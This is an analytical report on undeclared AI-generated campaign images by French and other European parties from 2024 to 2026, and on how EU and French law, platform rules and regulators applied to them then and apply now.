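The European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025) states that researchers and fact-checkers found at least 131 instances of undeclared AI-generated content during the campaign, particularly from five national parties in France, Belgium and Italy. A longer staff document published with it attributes the figure to DFRLab, Alliance4Europe and AI Forensics. The staff document names RN and Lega but not Reconquête, and notes that using AI-generated images without watermarks was not in line with commitment 3(b).

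The figure of 131 is best read as a rough sum of three overlapping investigations, since the staff document does not break it down. AI Forensics alone had found AI-generated images from five French parties, so adding Lega and at least one Belgian party should give seven or more, not five. DFRLab and Alliance4Europe both examined Salvini's posts, so some may have been counted twice. If the total includes all 51 French posts, it includes many from after the European election.

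The Commission criticised breaches of the code only mildly. The staff document acknowledges "some instances" of AI-generated images that went against the commitments, without naming the signatory responsible. The main report calls the signing of the code a positive step and suggests that campaigns would be fairer if more parties, including national ones, made such pledges. Neither document mentions any action against the ID Party or RN in its passages on AI and fair campaigning.

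The Commission had also surveyed the parties. The staff document credits six European parties with good practices under the code, including briefing their members and holding post-election reviews. The ID Party is not among the six. There is no public sign that it held the review it had promised, though its omission does not prove that it skipped one. The European Free Alliance, a European party, reported that it had labelled its AI-generated content.

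Almost 60 national parties replied to the survey, and most gave no details about their use of AI. One French party did not appear to follow the code but had its own ethics commission and a charter for candidates. The staff document does not name the party, so it is unclear whether it was RN, Reconquête or another party.

Gillibrand and Ganley's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in European Union Elections* examines the code alongside the EU's binding laws and identifies enforcement and transparency as the main difficulties. Enforcement was only part of the problem with the French images, because even a code with heavy fines would not have applied to RN or Reconquête unless they had signed it or the rules had covered national parties automatically.

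The European alliance behind the ID Party soon reorganised. Shortly after the legislative elections, Bardella became chairman of a new group in the European Parliament, Patriots for Europe, according to the encyclopaedia article *Jordan Bardella*. The ID Party, which had made its promises for the 2024 European elections, was later renamed Patriots.eu. AI Forensics found that most of the AI-generated content French parties posted during the 2026 municipal campaign still had no label.

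## Did law or platform rules require a label in 2024, and do they now?

No rule in force in 2024 required French parties to label all their AI-generated images. EU law required the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections but left them some choice in how they did so, and the relevant French criminal law covered only depictions of real people. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations that publish realistic AI fakes to disclose them. That rule would cover some of the 2024 posters, but probably not the most obviously artificial ones.

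### What the platforms had to do in 2024

The strongest rule was the Digital Services Act (DSA), which binds platforms. It places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram and X, where AI Forensics found all 51 posts. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess any actual or foreseeable negative effects on elections and public debate, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures in response.

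Platforms can reduce the risk by marking AI-generated images prominently, as Arcom's *Rapport sur la campagne en vue des élections municipales* (2026) explains. Arcom is France's media regulator and coordinates the DSA's application there. But the DSA gives such marking only as an example, and only for images that resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. A platform could argue that it had reduced the risk in other ways. The DSA also does not require parties to label their own posts.

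In March 2024 the European Commission published guidelines on how platforms should apply these articles to elections. Romano and colleagues write that the guidelines require clear labels on AI-generated images that resemble real people or places and present them as real or misrepresent them, and conclude that the platforms directly violated this requirement. In *Elections*, a study published by the French data protection authority (CNIL), Leautier (2024) describes the DSA as binding but the guidelines as good practice and recommended measures. Leautier's description is more accurate. A platform that ignored the advice on labels did not automatically break the law, but it still had to show that it was dealing with the risk.

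According to Leautier, the guidelines covered labels added by the platforms themselves, as well as giving users tools to mark AI-generated content, requiring users to disclose it, and detecting manipulated material.

The AI Elections Accord of February 2024 was voluntary. Google, Meta, TikTok, X and other technology companies signed it, but political parties did not. Its seven goals included attaching signals of origin to AI-generated files, detecting deceptive content on platforms and responding to it quickly. The accord defined deceptive content as convincing fakes of candidates, officials and other people involved in an election, or false information about how to vote. That definition could cover a convincing fake of Macron but would not cover a picture of anonymous migrants.

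Meta and X also had their own rules, but neither required a party to label an ordinary still image. Meta announced in April 2024 that it would start adding a "Made with AI" label the following month when it detected industry-standard signals in a file or when the person posting it disclosed the use of AI. It required users to disclose this only for photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio. Its rules for political advertisements did cover realistic still images, but the posts AI Forensics found appear to have been unpaid.

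X banned synthetic or manipulated media that was likely to deceive people and cause harm, including widespread confusion on public issues. It could label or remove such posts, but had no general rule requiring labels on AI-generated images.

Romano and colleagues found no label from a party or a platform on any of the 51 posts, and accused both the parties and the platforms of "critical negligence". Twenty-five of the posts were on Facebook and Instagram, where Meta was introducing its labels at the time. Either the files no longer contained a signal that Meta could read, or Meta missed it. Party staff could easily have removed such a signal accidentally, for example by screenshotting a finished poster.

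The Commission can investigate and fine platforms under the DSA. It had already opened proceedings against Facebook and Instagram when Leautier wrote in July 2024, but it is not known to have acted against any platform over the French posters.

### French law on images of real people

French criminal law applied to whoever published an image, including a party. Article 226-8 of the Penal Code already made it an offence to publish a montage of a person's words or image without their consent, unless it was obviously a montage or the publisher said so. Article 15 of the law of 21 May 2024 extended the offence to algorithm-generated visual or audio content depicting a person. The change took effect on 23 May, just over two weeks before the European vote. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a €15,000 fine, or two years and €45,000 if the content appears online.

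Which rule applied to the posters of Macron and von der Leyen depends on when they were published. Rassemblement National (RN) shared its "submersion migratoire" poster on 2 May, before the AI wording applied, so a prosecutor would probably have had to rely on the older rule about montages. On 4 June, when the new wording was in force, Reconquête started publishing the posters that AI Forensics lists.

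Macron and von der Leyen presumably had not consented, so the main question is whether viewers could see at once that AI had made the picture. If they could, the party has a good defence. A convincing image without a notice could be an offence, even if its slogan was lawful political opinion. Romano and colleagues wrote that many AI-generated images were still reasonably easy to detect, but they meant from clues that expert reviewers can spot and ordinary viewers may miss. A court would therefore have to consider each poster separately.

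The article's wording adds another uncertainty. It applies if the content is not obviously artificial "or" if the publisher does not disclose that it is. Taken literally, this could make even an obvious fake illegal without a notice. The more sensible reading is that a publisher complies if the content is obviously artificial or carries a notice, since a cartoonist would otherwise have to label every computer-generated caricature. No French court is known to have ruled on the 2024 posters.

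The article protects people whose image or words somebody has used, so it would not normally cover an AI-generated picture of anonymous migrants with invented faces. It could apply if the maker had started from a photograph of a real migrant, or if the result clearly resembled someone, even if few viewers knew that person's name.

Arcom lists several other French laws that can apply to AI-generated content during elections. One allows a judge to order measures within 48 hours against misleading factual claims spread deliberately, on a large scale and by artificial or automated means. Others punish false news that may disturb the peace, and fraud that diverts votes or persuades people not to vote. All of these laws require falsehood or fraud, so a missing label is not enough to break them. They would be difficult to use against a poster whose only text was "Stop mass immigration", because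 that is a demand rather than a factual claim.

The CNIL also wrote to party leaders before the legislative elections. Its AI department had noticed more AI-generated campaign material and deepfakes, according to Romano and colleagues. But the letter urged the leaders to respect voters' personal data, a separate issue from labelling. In July, Leautier wrote that the undisclosed images raised questions about the responsibility of the parties, the platforms and the services that had generated them.

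### What the law requires as of December 2026

The most important change is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires those who publish images to flag only some AI-generated content, although the headline of Euronews' *À partir de dimanche, l'obligation de signaler tout contenu généré par l'IA* (2026) refers to a duty to flag all of it.

Article 50 requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output in a form that software can read, usually with a watermark or information stored in the file. Organisations that use the generators must tell viewers when an image is a deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-generated or AI-manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The notice must be clear and appear by the time viewers first see the image.

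The AI Act's duties to disclose deepfakes and to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content both now apply. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, did not delay the disclosure duty, but it gave providers whose generators were on the market before August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

Under an exception for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the publisher must still disclose that the work contains AI-generated material, but may do so in a way that does not spoil it. A party that called its poster of Macron satire could use a discreet notice, but would still need one if the image met the definition of a deepfake.

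The other new law is the EU regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires political advertisements to carry a notice that identifies them as political and names the sponsor, but the notice does not have to mention AI. The table shows how the two laws would probably apply if somebody published the 2024 material today.

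| Material from 2024 | AI Act: must the publisher disclose AI? | Advertising regulation: does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing party image of Macron or von der Leyen | Yes | Uncertain if unpaid |
| Convincing party image of anonymous migrants | Probably, if it seems to show a real place or event | Uncertain if unpaid |
| Obviously artificial party poster | Probably not | Uncertain if unpaid |
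| Supporter's image reposted by Les Patriotes | Probably not | Uncertain if unpaid |
| The ID Party's paid video about migration | Yes, if its images look authentic | Yes |

The images of migrants are the hardest to classify under the AI Act. Viewers can mistake such an image for a news photograph even if the boat and beach in it don't exist, but the Act's definition requires a resemblance to something that does. A regulator could find that resemblance in a realistic picture of a Mediterranean landing. A party could reply that the image illustrated a policy and did not claim to record a particular event.

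The duty to disclose is also limited to whoever used the AI system, which would help Les Patriotes because the party mostly reposted other people's pictures. The Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and this may cover supporters such as FrexiToni. Reconquête and RN would find it harder to avoid responsibility for posters they had made or commissioned.

The advertising regulation covers messages by or for political actors that are normally provided for payment, through in-house activities or as part of an advertising campaign. A poster that party staff make and publish could count as an in-house activity, but many of the regulation's duties fall on companies that sell or publish advertising, and an ordinary post on X isn't sold as advertising. Even if the regulation applied, it would require disclosure of who was behind a poster, which the party's logo usually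 shows already.

Paid posts are rare in French campaigns. French law bans sponsored links and similar online advertising during the six months before the month of an election (Paquette and Rees, *Présidentielle 2027*, 2026). Rules that cover only paid advertisements therefore exclude most of what the parties publish online.

The AI Act also classifies systems intended to influence the outcome of an election as high-risk. According to Arcom, the duties on these systems start on 2 December 2027, after the next presidential election. The delay makes little difference to campaign posters because, as Leautier points out, most generative AI tools are not intended to influence elections, even if people can use them to influence voters.

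It is also uncertain how quickly anyone will enforce Article 50 in France. In July 2026 Parliament was still debating a bill that would adapt French law to the AI Act and make Arcom responsible for some of the Act's provisions.

### The municipal elections of 2026

France held the two rounds of its municipal elections on 15 and 22 March 2026, more than four months before Article 50 applied. AI Forensics examined the parties' official accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube between 14 January and 14 March. It used the method of its 2024 study but looked only at parties competing in the elections.

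Most of the AI-generated content had no label, even though some of it carried a watermark such as SynthID, which Google's tools add to their output. For a watermark to lead to a label, the platform must have software that can read it and must choose to act on the result.

AI Forensics also found that parties increasingly used AI to replace human-made campaign material. The pictures were both cartoonish and photorealistic, and some still carried anti-immigrant messages. Use was most pronounced on the right and far right, particularly by Reconquête and by Renaissance, Macron's centrist party. The French Communist Party had a single case. Renaissance, whose founder had been a frequent subject of the far right's images, had no posts on the 2024 list, so the technique had spread beyond the parties that first used it heavily.

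Individual candidates used AI too. Paquette and Rees mention Reconquête's Sarah Knafo, who posted AI-generated images of rats in the streets of Paris, and a Socialist candidate with a poster inspired by *Star Wars*. RN's Virginie Joron in Strasbourg and a centre-right candidate in Grenoble also used AI. These cases suggest that a search of official party accounts understates how widely AI had spread across the political spectrum. *L’IA dans les élections municipales 2026*, a research brief, treats generating posters as a legitimate use, distinct from abuses such as defamatory deepfakes and misleading images.

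AI-generated campaign material also went unlabelled outside France. The University of Amsterdam (2026) reported that 90% of the AI-generated content its tracker found in that year's Dutch local elections had no label. In Lelystad, candidates of the far-right PVV were responsible for 37 of the 46 AI items.

Arcom paid more attention to deception and foreign interference than to party posters. In the Creuse department, AI-generated images targeted several candidates, and the outgoing mayor of Guéret filed a defamation complaint over one that suggested she had enriched herself. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, detected a network of inauthentic websites and accounts attacking candidates in Toulouse and Marseille, partly with AI-generated content. Still, Arcom recorded no major incident on either election weekend.

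Arcom, the French regulator, had limited influence over the platforms. The European Commission's election guidelines apply to local elections only if a risk assessment finds actual or foreseeable harm to the vote. Arcom found that the platforms' rules on AI varied widely. Some platforms banned misleading AI content on important public issues, while others only labelled it. X refused to meet Arcom individually and did not say how many French-speaking moderators it had.

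The most serious known consequence of AI use in these elections was in Vars, a commune in the Hautes-Alpes. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the vote there on 4 December because of an AI-generated video ridiculing the outgoing mayor, according to *La justice annule les municipales de Vars après un deepfake* (Loupia, 2026). Voters had received the video by text message and WhatsApp until the day of the election, and the rival list won by six votes, so even a small effect could have changed the result. But the use of AI alone does not invalidate an election. In October 2025 the same court ruled that using AI to write a candidate's election statement did not affect the vote's validity, as Paquette and Rees report.

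### Before the 2027 presidential election

franceinfo's *Des partis aux électeurs, l’IA redessine déjà la campagne présidentielle de 2027* (2026) expects AI to play an unprecedented role in the presidential campaign. No French party is known to have promised to label its AI-generated images in that campaign, and the official preparations concentrate on other issues. The commission that checks campaign accounts has warned candidates that they must be able to prove their right to reproduce the pictures and videos they share, including AI-generated ones. Paquette and Rees consider this difficult, because AI models often draw on copyrighted material without telling the user. The instruction concerns copyright, so a candidate could follow it and still publish an unlabelled image.

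Arcom plans a "stress test" with the platforms and public authorities before the presidential election, and intends to involve the Commission more closely than it did in the municipal elections. The DSA guidelines will apply without the special condition for local votes. The election will be the first French presidential vote since Article 50 took effect, so parties that publish convincing deepfakes will be legally required to disclose them, whether or not they have promised to.
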